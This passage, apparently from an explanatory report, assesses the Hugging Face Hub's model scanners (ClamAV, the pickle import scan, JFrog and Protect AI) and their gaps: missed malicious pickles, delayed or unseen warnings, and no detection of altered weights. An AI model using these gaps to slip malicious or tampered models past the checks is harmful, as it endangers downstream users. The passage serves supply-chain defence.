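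The count can also understate the harm. A company might download a model once, copy it to a thousand of its own servers and use it to answer questions from millions of customers. The owner can use the calculation to decide how urgently to warn people, but not to work out how many were affected.

### What the Hub's scanners test

Hugging Face's oldest scanner, ClamAV, is an ordinary antivirus program that looks for known malware. It flagged none of the repositories in the 2022 snapshot that Jiang and colleagues studied. This is weak evidence that the repositories were safe, because ClamAV does not detect attacks that use pickle files, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

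A separate scanner handles pickle files. It reads a file's instructions without running them and lists the Python functions the file would import. The Hub highlights functions that would look suspicious in a weights file, such as one that can run system commands. This method depends on identifying dangerous functions, and Hugging Face warns that it maintains its lists as best it can and that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

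The Hub also displays scan results from two security companies. JFrog's scanner checks whether any code it finds in a model is harmful, while Protect AI's covers several formats, including pickle and Keras, according to Hugging Face. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found no documented security measures on the rival PyTorch Hub.

The scanners still miss things, as they did with ARTEX's second model in November 2026. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs also found two models on the Hub containing malicious code that connected to an outside server. The models looked more like a test of a new technique than an active attack.

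Scanners can also flag harmless files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, which is why JFrog's scanner is designed to work out what the code does. A stricter scanner that rejected every function not on an approved list would catch more new attacks, but it would also flag harmless models with unusual designs. Hugging Face does not seem to have published how often its scanners miss attacks or raise false alarms.

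A warning may also arrive too late or go unseen. A scan can take a few minutes, and a file downloaded 1,000 times an hour would be downloaded about 83 times in five minutes. A file with no badge may still be waiting for a scan or may have caused an error. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the Hub's warnings as a little tag next to the file. The tag appears on the model's web page, which a server doesn't open when it downloads the model automatically.

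None of these scanners can detect altered weights, because they look for known malware and code that could do harm, and weights are only numbers. Hugging Face could warn users whenever a weights file changes, but developers change these files so often for good reasons that many people would soon ignore the warnings.
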